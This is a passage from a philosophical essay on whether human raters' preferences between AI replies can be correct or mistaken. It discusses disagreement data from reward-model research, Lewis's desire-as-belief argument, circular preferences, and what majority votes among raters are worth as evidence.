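Making fit relative seems better, because it lets people say both things they want to say, that the mother isn't mistaken and that her child's life is worth no more than the other child's. Its weakness is that it needs a list of the ties that count. Being someone's mother counts, and owning shares in the company that made one child's swimsuit presumably doesn't. Defining the ties that count as the ones that make a preference fitting would be circular.

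Oddie offers a way to avoid relativity altogether. When two skiers both want to win the gold medal, in a sense they want the same thing, though only one can have it. Each wants to have a property, being the winner, rather than for the world to be a certain way. Similarly, the mother and the other parents all prefer being someone whose child survives to being someone whose child drowns, so they agree completely and are all correct. But people also have preferences about states of the world, and these can conflict with their preferences about themselves. Oddie imagines an asteroid that will destroy either your planet or a slightly more valuable one. You should prefer surviving to dying, and apparently you should also prefer that the more valuable planet survive. He doesn't think this conflict defeats his view, since on most theories people can't have everything it is fitting to want. Still,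 a person's fitting preferences may not determine which planet to save.

Most raters are in the passer-by's position, but users who rate their own conversations often aren't. If a landlord and a tenant each ask for a letter about the same broken boiler, each may fittingly prefer a draft that argues their own side well. Designers who pool their ratings to find out which draft is better are combining answers to different questions, since each person judged how well a draft served their own side.

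### Why one score per reply isn't enough

A standard reward model gives each reply one score, which can't represent parity. Suppose half the raters give warmth a weight of 0.4 and half give it 0.6, and nobody makes random errors. They split evenly between B and C. They also split evenly between B and the clearer version of C, which wins by 7.1 to 6.2 with the first group and loses by 6.4 to 6.8 with the second. But all of them prefer the clearer version of C to the original. In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means equal scores, so B and both versions of C should all have the same score. Raters should then split evenly between the two versions of C, but they unanimously prefer the clearer one. No set of single scores fits these votes, and adding random error would make the votes less clear-cut without removing the conflict.

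The scores also don't show designers why raters disagree. Half the raters might choose one reply because they believe a false claim about heart attacks, while the other half know it's false and choose the other reply. The votes would again split evenly and the scores would be equal. It would be reasonable to let the system give either reply in the case of B and C, but here half the votes are mistakes, and the designers ought to find out which half.

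Disagreement of this sort is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets whose public versions had given only combined results. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each reply from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. The researchers called a pair diverging if people disagreed about which reply was preferable and at least one person had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs were diverging, and in HelpSteer2, 24 per cent were. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one person thought the first reply significantly better and at least one other thought the second significantly better.

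To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

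Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual predilections and not from annotators' errors, but their figures support a weaker claim. They inferred the causes from the replies and didn't ask the raters for their reasons. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new examples from each dataset to check the method, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6). Even if raters did disagree about length, it doesn't follow that both sides were entitled to their view. Some readers want 350 words about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace and others want 50, which is plausibly a matter of taste. But a rater who prefers the longer reply because length looks like effort has made a mistake, and the researchers would count his vote in the same category.

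Raters may also choose different replies because a request is ambiguous. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software. One reply described itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other played along by displaying a command prompt. Raters who chose different replies may have had different ideas of what the user wanted. If so, they could agree about which reply was better on each interpretation, and there would be no disagreement about value to assess.

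### Models that predict the split

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify these pairs. A good model would give the two replies similar scores when people disagree and very different scores when they agree. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen diverging pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing would get 0.5. Models that give each reply a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, even when the researchers trained them on every individual judgment instead of the majority's. The same was true of two larger existing reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters. In all these models, the gap between the two replies' scores was about as large when people disagreed as when they agreed.

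The researchers then trained models to predict a spread of scores for each reply. In one design, a reply's score follows a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two replies' scores then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for the fact that a person tends to judge similar replies similarly. A difference of less than 0.5 either way counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares of each answer match what the raters said.

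Suppose two replies have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68 per cent of people will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20 per cent ties, with 23 per cent significantly preferring each reply. A model with one score per reply would make the same prediction in both cases.

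This design reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted which reply people chose as well as the standard models did, with about 66 and 68 per cent accuracy. Another design, which predicts how many people will give a reply each score from 1 to 5, was best at finding disagreement on HelpSteer2 (0.65) but slightly less accurate about choices (66 per cent). Both designs found disagreement modestly better than guessing would. Given one pair of replies that people agreed on and one that they didn't, even the best of these models would wrongly rate the agreed pair as more contested about a third of the time.

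Similar problems arise when developers test AI systems, because they often use a language model to judge which of two replies is better. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of diverging pairs, compared with 73.1 per cent of pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether the system should have answered or refused, the judge favoured the answer in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent. A system that its developer had deliberately made cautious would therefore score lower, though many of the human raters would have approved of its refusals.

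Zhang and colleagues propose using their models to find contested requests and remove them from such tests. They tried this on WildBench, a set of test requests from real users, and checked by hand the 50 requests their model ranked most divisive. Of these, 21 involved disagreement about whether to refuse and 8 were ambiguous. Removing contested requests would stop the judge from penalising a permissible policy. But some refusals are plainly right or wrong, however many people disagree, and removing those requests would also hide real failures.

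A wide spread of scores is evidence that people disagree, but designers still need to find out whether anyone is mistaken. They could use the model to choose which pairs to investigate, and give the raters on both sides whatever information they lacked. If the raters who preferred reply A learn that nobody could know whether its central claim was true, and most of them switch to B, their original preference probably depended on an error. If Maya and Tom learn everything there is to know about the daughter and still disagree about B and C, the designers have some reason to think that either reply is acceptable.

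## Where rational preference differs from rational belief

Maya and Tom may know everything relevant about replies B and C and still disagree without either being wrong, whereas if two people know everything relevant about a railway timetable and disagree about when the last train leaves, at least one of them is wrong. Philosophers have found other differences between preference and belief, and some think these show that preferences can't be correct or mistaken. But the question here is whether preferences are like emotions, and a difference between preference and belief weakens that comparison only if emotions are like beliefs in that respect.

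### The shopping list and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man buying what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists, but the man's bag contains margarine. The man's mistake is in his shopping, and he can correct it by going back for butter, while the detective's is in his writing, and he can correct it by crossing out "butter".

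Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, ought to change if it doesn't match the world. When a desire, like the shopping list, doesn't match the world, the person tries to change the world. Some philosophers conclude that only beliefs can be mistaken. If Maya prefers that the grieving daughter get reply A and the company sends B, Maya may be disappointed, but she hasn't necessarily made an error.

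That is true, but it concerns only whether she gets what she prefers. We can also ask whether the shopping list was a good one. If the man wrote "peanuts" and his son is allergic to them, he should have written something else, and buying the peanuts doesn't improve the list. Similarly, Maya may get what she prefers and still have preferred the worse reply. A sceptic will say that the man's only mistake was to forget the allergy, but that is Hume's argument, and direction of fit adds nothing to it.

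Emotions show that an attitude can both respond to the world and move someone to change it. A woman who is afraid of a dog ought to stop being afraid when she learns that it is harmless, just as she ought to stop believing that it is dangerous. But her fear also moves her to get away. In Mason's examples, people criticise the motivation in an emotion too, as when Sophie's wish to hide is out of proportion to her faux pas. These examples count against the objection that the woman's fear is really a belief and a separate desire, and that only the belief can be mistaken.

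Preferences are in some ways less directed at changing the world than fear is. Someone may prefer that her grandfather died in his sleep rather than in pain, though she can do nothing about it. Raters who prefer one reply to another never send either to anyone. So direction of fit gives us no reason to think that emotions can be mistaken but preferences can't.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

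A bolder view is that a rational person's desires always match her beliefs about what is good. David Lewis called this "desire as belief" and tried to prove it false in two papers, from 1988 and 1996. His argument seems to count against the view that Maya's preference is a belief that reply A is better.

In its simple form, the view treats everything as either good or not good. Let p be some claim, and let G be the claim that it would be good if p were true. How much a person desires p, on a scale from 0 to 1, then equals the probability she gives to G. Lewis also assumes that she revises her beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, by ruling out whatever her evidence excludes and keeping the probabilities of the remaining possibilities in the same proportions. Finally, he assumes that learning p doesn't change how much she desires p.

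His simpler version of the argument, from 1996, has four steps.

1. Before she learns p, her desire for p equals the probability of G.
2. After she learns p, her desire for p equals the probability of G given p.
3. Learning p doesn't change her desire, so these probabilities must be equal. In other words, G is independent of p.
4. This has to remain true whatever else she learns, but some evidence makes it false.

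Suppose Maya's company may move to a new office. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will move and a 0.4 chance that moving would be good, and she treats the two questions as independent. Then a colleague who is never wrong about the management tells her, "If it's a bad idea, they're doing it." This rules out only the possibility that moving is a bad idea and the company won't do it.

| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
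|---|---|---|
| The company moves, and moving is good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| The company moves, and moving is bad | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| The company stays, and moving would be good | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| The company stays, and moving would be bad | 0.3 | 0 |

The remark raises the probability that moving would be good from 0.4 to about 0.57, so on the view Lewis argues against, Maya should desire the move more. But among the cases where the company moves, the probability that moving is good is still 0.4. If she then learns that the company is moving, her desire for the move should fall back to 0.4, which contradicts the assumption that learning something is true doesn't change how much she desires it.

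Lewis concluded that we should give up the desire-as-belief claim. Hájek and Pettit explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that saying desires match beliefs only roughly or in proportion doesn't help, because other evidence can produce much larger gaps between the two.

### Desiring what you already have

It makes sense for Maya to lose enthusiasm, though. After the colleague's remark, she knows that the company would stay only if moving were a good idea, so the news that it is moving is evidence that the move is a bad idea. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, argue more generally that when a fact is correlated with its own desirability, we shouldn't expect a person to desire it just as much after learning it. Without such a correlation, Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise, so they think his argument is valid only when one of its premises is implausible.

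Bradley and List also describe a kind of mind for which the contradiction never arises. They divide each possible world into two parts, the plain facts and the facts about what is good. If a person regards the two parts as independent, learning plain facts won't change her mind about what is good. Both desire as belief and Lewis's assumption about learning p can then hold together, at least for plain facts. But this fails once she learns something that mixes the two parts, such as the colleague's remark. The construction shows that the two claims are compatible, but not that real people can always keep them so.

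Stefánsson and Bradley's *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) goes further and argues that the assumption about learning p is false. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, on which the desirability of a claim is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. News that was certain all along is neither welcome nor unwelcome, so we can give it a value of zero. The theory then implies that

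V(p) × P(p) + V(not p) × P(not p) = 0

where V is desirability and P is probability. Suppose a patient is waiting to hear whether a lump is benign. If she thinks the chances are even, good news might be worth 50 to her and bad news −50. If she is already 99 per cent sure that the lump is benign, good news is worth only 1, and bad news −99. Once she is certain, hearing it again is worth nothing. In Jeffrey's words, "one who believes that a proposition is true cannot desire that it be true". Stefánsson and Bradley note that economists' measures behave in the same way. If we measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it, it disappears once she believes it is satisfied.

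A healthy person who knows she is healthy still prefers health to illness. In both of the patient's uncertain states, good news is worth 100 more than bad news, so her preference between the two outcomes stays the same even as her desire for one of them falls almost to zero. Stefánsson and Bradley similarly point out that the ranking of possible worlds can stay fixed while the numbers attached to it change. This matters for raters because they report rankings, while Lewis's argument is about how strongly someone desires a single thing and doesn't directly concern whether she ranks it above another.

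Lewis defended his assumption by arguing that a description of a possibility in every relevant respect already includes what would be good in it, so we don't need to consult our own opinions. On this view, if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, he would have to say that this would be good, though he doesn't think pain is good. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that such a description would have to include a verdict on its own goodness. Someone can think that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view about whether it would be good *for that to be good*, so a defender of desire as belief needn't accept that there are descriptions of this kind.

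### From probable goodness to expected goodness

Simple desire as belief has another problem that doesn't depend on Lewis's proof. In an example from Stefánsson and Bradley, your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and are about to drown. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving her alone, but you can't be twice as certain that it would be good, because no probability is greater than 1. If you were 90 per cent sure about saving Ann and 95 per cent sure about saving both, the view would make saving both only about 5 per cent more desirable than saving Ann alone.

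The obvious remedy is to allow degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires a thing as much as she expects good from it:

V(p) = the sum, over every degree of goodness i, of i × P(things are good to degree i, given p)

Suppose the outcome has a goodness of 1 if one friend survives and 2 if both do, and that Bob has a one-in-ten chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann. If Ann survives, the expected goodness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 1.1. If both survive, it is 2. Broome says that followers of Hume and their opponents can both accept the formula. They will disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good each outcome is.

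Broome's account shows more clearly than Lewis's proof why a preference isn't just a belief that one option is better. Suppose a user asks an AI model about a headache. One reply recommends rest and water, and a more cautious one adds that the user should see a doctor today. A rater thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the headache is harmless, in which case the first reply is better by 1 point. If it isn't harmless, the cautious reply is better by 20. On average the cautious reply is better by 1.1 points, so the rater should prefer it even though she believes the first reply is probably better.

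She might answer that the cautious reply is better *to send*, given what anyone can know about the headache. That is also a reasonable use of "better", and the designers don't specify in their question which meaning they intend. If the headache turns out to be harmless, her preference was warranted on either meaning, but it was fitting only if "better" means better to send.

Fear, unlike belief, should depend on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A woman who finds a lump may believe that it is probably harmless and still be afraid, and her fear may be fitting, because even a small chance of cancer is a danger. Emotions also change when uncertainty ends. Nobody hopes for a test result that she already knows, though she may be glad of it. So if desire differs from belief in these ways, it resembles emotion in that respect.

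Lewis accepted that his argument doesn't refute a view close to Broome's. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, discusses a version on which a person's desire for p equals the probability, given p, that something objectively good happens. Lewis called it comparatively simple and unproblematic, and didn't try to refute it. Campbell suggests that Lewis thought it had no real chance of being true, because it implies that rational people with the same evidence and the same starting assumptions would ultimately desire the same things. People who think Maya and Tom can permissibly disagree will share that doubt, but Lewis's proof doesn't settle whether there is a single standard for everyone.

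### Goodness that depends on the person

Stefánsson and Bradley point out that the probabilities in Broome's formula are already conditional on p, so learning p can't change them. If the degrees of goodness are also fixed, the formula implies that desire never changes when someone learns p, an assumption they reject. They solve this by letting "good to degree i" cover different possibilities as the person's attitudes change. An outcome that was well above what she expected yesterday may be exactly what she expects today, and so move to a lower degree without becoming worse than any of its alternatives.

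Hájek and Pettit had already used a similar idea against Lewis. Lewis's proof assumes that G is the same claim throughout. On some theories of ethics it isn't, because "good" works rather like "here". If "the move is good" means "I approve of the move", then what Maya is saying changes when her attitudes do. The probability of the old claim may rise to 0.57, but her desire now has to match the probability of a different claim.

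Lewis anticipated this reply and called it too easy, because anyone can find, for each of their desires, some claim whose probability matches it. Hájek and Pettit answer that the reply succeeds even if it is easy, and that several well-known theories of ethics make goodness depend on the speaker. But these theories make it hard to explain disagreement. If Maya says that A is good and a colleague says it isn't, each has accurately reported an attitude and neither has contradicted the other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people assume their minds work alike, so a difference in approval is a sign that something has gone wrong with someone's attitude.

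Even with that suggestion, a theory on which "good" means "I approve" leaves little room for mistaken preferences, since a rater who examined her own feelings carefully could hardly be wrong. Hájek and Pettit's other proposal leaves more room. It draws on the view, held by many philosophers, that an act is right if it can be expected to do the most good *given what the agent believes*. What is right for someone then changes with her evidence, which blocks Lewis's proof, but what is good needn't depend on her. The rater who prefers the cautious reply about the headache is using "better" in much this way, and she can still be wrong about how much harm a missed diagnosis does.

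Philosophers have suggested several other escapes.

- Campbell argues that Lewis begs the question. Anyone who accepts desire as belief, he says, has to understand the probability that p is good as the probability of a good outcome *given p*, and learning p can't change that. This leads to another of Lewis's proofs, which purports to show that no claim can have a probability that always matches a conditional one. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument, and a disputed one.
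- Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, propose three escapes: to use a decision theory based on what acts cause, to say that the proof applies only to impossibly ideal reasoners, or to deny that decision theory can express the view Lewis is attacking. The case of Ann and Bob counts against the causal version if it keeps only two levels of goodness.

None of these disputes affects whether raters can believe that one reply is better, or whether such a belief can be true. The theorem rules out one way of calculating how strongly a rational person desires something, and only if we also assume that getting it won't weaken her desire. The more useful lesson for designers is that confidence differs from strength of preference. A rater may be certain that one reply is slightly better, or think it only a little more likely than not that one is far better. Asking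 raters "How sure are you?" won't reveal how much better they think the reply is.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Preferences, like beliefs, can be incoherent, and Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that we can often recognise incoherence without knowing anything about the person's situation. If a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the designers can see that something is wrong without reading the replies. Her preferences violate transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

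People with inconsistent beliefs must have at least one false belief, but such a circle of preferences may seem merely odd. The usual explanation of what is wrong with it, the money pump, dates from the 1950s. Suppose Lena prefers a weekend in Leeds to one in Bath, York to Leeds, and Bath to York. She has a voucher for Bath. She pays a dealer £1 to swap it for a Leeds voucher, another £1 to swap Leeds for York, and another £1 to swap York for Bath. She now has a Bath voucher again but is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

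One limit of the argument is that Lena might foresee the later offers. When she holds Leeds, she knows that if she takes York she will go on to pay for Bath, so her choice is between keeping Leeds and ending up with Bath and less money. She prefers Leeds to Bath, so she refuses York. If refusing ends the offers, she has paid £1 for an exchange she wanted, and nobody has exploited her. Defenders have designed longer series of offers that exploit people who look ahead, but these need stronger assumptions about how people plan and what they would do if the offers continued.

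Even a better-designed money pump would show at most that Lena's preferences aren't useful to have. Losing money is bad for her, but it doesn't show that any of her preferences fails to match its object. If she lived where nobody traded, or if a generous dealer paid people to have circular preferences, hers would cost her nothing and would be just as incoherent. Raters are already in the first situation, since nobody offers them trades between replies.

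There is a better explanation if preferences have to match what is better. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, it seems to follow that X is better than Z, so a rater with circular preferences can't be ranking the better reply higher every time. On this explanation, the circle matters because it is a sign of a mistake, much as inconsistent beliefs are a sign that at least one of them is false. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt that "better than" is always transitive, and anyone who agrees with them will find the circle less worrying.

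Such a sign can lead designers to a bad reason. Suppose a rater ranks three replies on three qualities and, in each pair, chooses the reply that ranks higher on more qualities.

| Reply | Warmth | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Y | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Z | Worst | Best | Middle |

A rater prefers reply X to Y for its warmth and clarity, Y to Z for its warmth and brevity, and Z to X for its clarity and brevity. Each choice sounds reasonable by itself, but together they form a circle. Her mistake is to count the qualities on which a reply wins but ignore how much it wins by.

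But preferences can form a circle without any of them being a mistake on its own. The rater described earlier prefers C to B and B to the clearer version of C, and each preference is permissible. Everyone should also prefer the clearer version of C to the original, and these three preferences form a circle. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a similar objection to the view that incoherence always involves at least one attitude that the person's reasons don't support. You may have good enough reason to go to the supermarket but also be free to stay at home, and you know that you can only get there by bike. You are then allowed to intend to go, and allowed not to intend to get on your bike, but you can't coherently do both.

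When options are on a par, people have latitude in which one they prefer. Beliefs seem to be different, because evidence plausibly never supports both a claim and its denial. Because of this latitude, a circle in a rater's preferences gives the designers a reason to ask what she was weighing, but it isn't enough to show that any particular rating is an error.

In this respect preferences resemble beliefs more than emotions do. A person can be both glad and sad about one event, such as the friend's new job, without having to give up either feeling. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report the view that incoherence, in the narrow sense, occurs only among attitudes that respond to judgment, such as beliefs and intentions, and not among perceptions. If Tappolet is right that emotions are something like perceptions, even dread of flying isn't incoherent in this sense, though it is still mistaken. The comparison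 with emotion fails here because people hold preferences to a stricter standard than emotions, so its failure doesn't support the view that preferences are beyond rational criticism.

### Whether people can reason with preferences

When someone notices that her beliefs don't fit together, she can often fix them by reasoning. For example, she tells herself that Rome is warmer than Paris and Paris is warmer than Oslo, and comes to believe that Rome is warmer than Oslo. Broome asks in *Reasoning with Preferences?* (2006) whether people can do something similar with preferences. For Broome, being rational largely means having coherent attitudes, while reasoning is something a person does and only one way to become coherent.

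Suppose Maya prefers reply X to reply Y and Y to Z, but has no preference yet between X and Z. She might reason, "I prefer X to Y and Y to Z, so I prefer X to Z." But this gives her only a false belief about herself. She might conclude instead that she *ought* to prefer X to Z. That may be true, but she could accept it and still have no preference between them. Or she might reason that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, so X is better than Z. This is good reasoning, but it uses beliefs about the replies, and her preferences may or may not follow.

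Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, hold that people reason directly with preferences, forming new ones from those they already have, just as they form intentions from beliefs and other intentions. They distinguish this reasoning *in* attitudes, by which a person forms new attitudes, from reasoning *about* attitudes, by which she discovers which ones she has. Their view seems true to experience. Someone choosing a flat may think "I'd rather have the quiet one than the big one, and the big one than the cheap one", and find that she has decided against the cheap one. But a sceptic can say that she was really reasoning about which flat was better, and that her preference changed along with her opinion.

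Whether a person can reason her way to a preference probably depends on what a preference is. If it is a ranking that guides her choices, she may be able to work out the rest of the ranking from the parts she has, much as she would complete a plan. If it is a stronger liking for one reply than for another, reasoning is unlikely to produce it directly, since nobody comes to like a reply by inferring that she should. Emotions are no easier to control by reasoning, yet we still criticise the nervous flyer's fear. So an attitude can be open to criticism even if a person can't argue herself into or out of it.

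### No agreed way of keeping score

We can check beliefs about uncertain events against what happens, which gives them a great practical advantage over preferences. A standard method, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. For a rain forecast, the outcome counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain therefore gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

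If it rains on seven days out of ten, someone who says "70 per cent" every day gets an average penalty of 0.21, while someone who always says "50 per cent" or always says "90 per cent" gets 0.25. The method therefore rewards people for being exactly as confident as the facts justify. Statisticians disagree about which scoring rule is best, but all of the rules compare the forecast with what happened.

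Nothing that happens after Maya chooses A plays this role. The daughter might feel comforted, or she might later find out that nobody could have known what the reply told her. The designers could record either event, but to use it as a score they would first have to decide how much it matters, which is part of what the raters were asked to judge. Even the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report for reward models measures only how well the models predict people's choices. If every rater made the same mistake, a model that copied it perfectly would be 100 per cent accurate.

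In some tasks the gap is smaller. If users want a program that sorts a list, designers can run the code, and a rater who prefers a program that fails over one that works has almost certainly made an error. But this test works only because everyone already agrees that a working program is better. When both programs work and raters disagree about which is easier to read, running the code can't show who is right.

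Emotions resemble preferences in how far they can be checked against outcomes. Accident statistics can show that flying is less dangerous than driving, so we can check some fears this way, but no statistics show how admirable a person is or how shameful an accent is. Yet most philosophers accept that admiration and shame can fail to fit their objects. The lack of an outcome to check against makes it harder to find out who is mistaken, but it doesn't show that nobody is.

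Preferences also lack the fixed scale that beliefs have. A probability of 0 means certainly false and a probability of 1 means certainly true, no matter whose belief it is. Utilities, the numbers decision theorists use to represent preferences, have no natural zero or unit. The same is true of everyday temperature scales, where 20°C seems twice as hot as 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. Likewise, it makes no sense to say that Maya wants A twice as much as B until we have fixed a zero point.

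Stefánsson and Bradley show what it can mean to say that one outcome is twice as desirable as another. With the outcome in which Ann and Bob both drown set at zero, saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. Designers could in principle ask raters to choose between gambles like this, but few rating forms include such choices. If one rater marks "much better" and another marks "slightly better", their preferences may differ, or they may only be using the scale differently.

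### Why a preference needs two objects

Maya can believe that reply A's central claim lacks support without thinking about any other reply, but she can only prefer A to something else. If she correctly prefers A to B, both replies may be excellent or both may be terrible. Even a thousand correct preferences among bad replies wouldn't show that all of them are bad.

Most emotions resemble belief here. People fear a dog or admire a teacher without comparing them with anything, and the fear or admiration is definitely for or against its object, which a preference needn't be. This difference counts partly against likening preference to emotion, but some emotions are comparative. A student who feels relief after an exam is responding to how much worse it could have been, and someone who envies a neighbour compares the neighbour's life with her own. Relief can still be mistaken, for example if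 the student turned two pages at once and missed the hardest question.

We can judge whether fear of a dog is fitting by examining the dog alone, but to judge whether a preference for A is fitting, we also have to know the alternative. Maya may be wrong to prefer A to B, but preferring A to a reply that blamed the daughter for her father's death would be correct.

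## Deciding how much weight preferences carry in learning values

If Maya's preference for reply A can be correct, it may be evidence that A is better. The strength of that evidence depends on how often preferences like hers are correct. Some attitudes, like the nervous flyer's dread, have a standard of correctness but seldom meet it.

### Three reasons to heed a preference

A preference can carry weight for reasons other than reliability. Suppose a restaurant owner is planning a new menu. She asks a food critic what he prefers because he is usually right about food, her regular customers because they will be eating it, and her cooks because it is their work too and she thinks they should have a say. If she found out that the critic had poor taste, she would stop consulting him, but she would still have reason to consult the cooks even if they had poor taste too.

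Preferences can therefore matter because they are evidence of what is better, because they are connected with the person's own welfare, or because the person has a claim to be heard. A poll that shows only how many people choose A gives the designers no reason to act unless they also appeal to one of these three considerations.

The ten raters are strangers to the grieving daughter, and the reply she receives won't affect their lives. As Coyne argues, being hired to rate replies doesn't give them any authority either. So their votes matter almost entirely as evidence. Nobody has asked the daughter for her own preference, which would matter for her welfare, and she also has a strong claim not to be misled.

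People easily confuse these reasons when they combine preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy an AI model that could generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, that is good evidence that they would enjoy it, but it doesn't settle whether a company should build the model, because the copyright holders also have claims. The designers might even give the copyright holders a veto.

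The usual argument for adding preferences together is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences obey the standard axioms of decision theory, as do those of the system acting for them, and that everyone agrees about how likely things are. Suppose also that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the system does too. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

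U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. The theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare. Maya's preference about a stranger's message isn't about her own welfare, so adding up ten such preferences doesn't give a total of anyone's welfare.

Even people's preferences about their own lives can be a poor guide to their welfare. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum point out that people adapt their preferences to what is available. A patient whose doctors have always been curt may be content with a curt reply but better off with a fuller one.

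### What a vote of seven to three is worth

Suppose that one of the two replies is better, that each rater picks it with probability p whichever one it is, and that the raters judge independently. If A is better, the chance that seven particular raters choose A and the other three choose B is p⁷(1 − p)³. If B is better, the chance is (1 − p)⁷p³. Dividing the first by the second gives

(p / (1 − p))⁴

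By Bayes' theorem, the designers should multiply their odds that A is better by this number.

| Chance that a rater picks the better reply | Odds for A multiply by | Chance that A is better, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 97% |

Depending on how accurate the raters are, the same seven votes can be strong evidence for A, no evidence, or evidence for B. Guessing also weakens the evidence sharply. If attentive raters are right 70 per cent of the time but half of all raters guess, average accuracy falls to 60 per cent, and the factor in favour of A falls from about 30 to about 5.

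The designers may also have other evidence. If they start with odds of four to one against A because its central claim has no support, a factor of 5 in A's favour raises their probability for A to only about 56 per cent. They would then have little reason to train the system on the majority's choice without looking further.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two counts, so it treats a vote of 52 to 48 as equally strong evidence as a vote of 7 to 3. But a hundred raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time would seldom split so evenly. So a vote this close is a reason to suspect that the raters' accuracy, p, is nearer to 0.5 for that pair, whatever it is for other pairs.

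### Condorcet's conditions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that large groups can be much more reliable than their members. His theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, and that each voter is more likely than not to choose it, makes errors independently of the others, and votes for the option they think correct. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

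All four conditions can fail for raters. Two replies may be on a par, so there is no correct choice for a majority to find. A bonus for agreeing with others can stop people from voting sincerely. On some questions, most people may do worse than chance. If most raters don't notice certain insults to a minority, for example, hiring more of the same raters will make the wrong verdict more likely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests choosing raters from the people the harm affects most, partly because they tend to know more about it.

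Independence is the condition designers can most easily overlook. Suppose raters all like reassurance. They choose the more reassuring reply 80 per cent of the time when it is better and 60 per cent of the time when it is worse. If the reassuring reply is better in half of the pairs, a single rater is right 80 per cent of the time in those pairs and 40 per cent in the others, or 60 per cent overall.

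Because the raters' errors fall on the same pairs, a crowd of a thousand would choose the reassuring reply almost every time. It would be right about only half the pairs, which is worse than one rater alone. Someone who knew only the overall figure would instead expect a large crowd to be nearly always right.

This changes what the seven votes for reply A are worth. A is the reassuring reply, so the factor is now

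(0.8 / 0.6)⁷ × (0.2 / 0.4)³ ≈ 0.94

The vote is no longer evidence for A, because the designers should have expected about six votes for A even if it was worse. If seven raters had chosen B instead, the odds for B would have risen 54-fold, because those raters would have gone against their usual leaning. These percentages are invented, but designers could estimate real ones from pairs that doctors had already assessed. Adding more raters can't remove a shared leaning. Ghafouri and colleagues found that their less consistent raters were also more lenient, which is a different kind of shared leaning.

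### Whether experience makes likings reliable

Whether raters do better than chance depends partly on how people come to like what they like. The philosopher Peter Railton is optimistic. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he opposes the view that feelings are mostly fast, automatic responses. He cites neuroscience research suggesting that the affective system learns flexibly from experience and keeps updating its estimates of what is worth seeking or avoiding.

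His main example is a defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is strong, but she has a growing sense that she isn't reaching the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She couldn't have derived this strategy from the facts she could state, but years in court had taught her to notice when jurors were turning away. The story is fictional, but strong chess players have a similar skill. They often see good moves at once and don't consider the bad ones.

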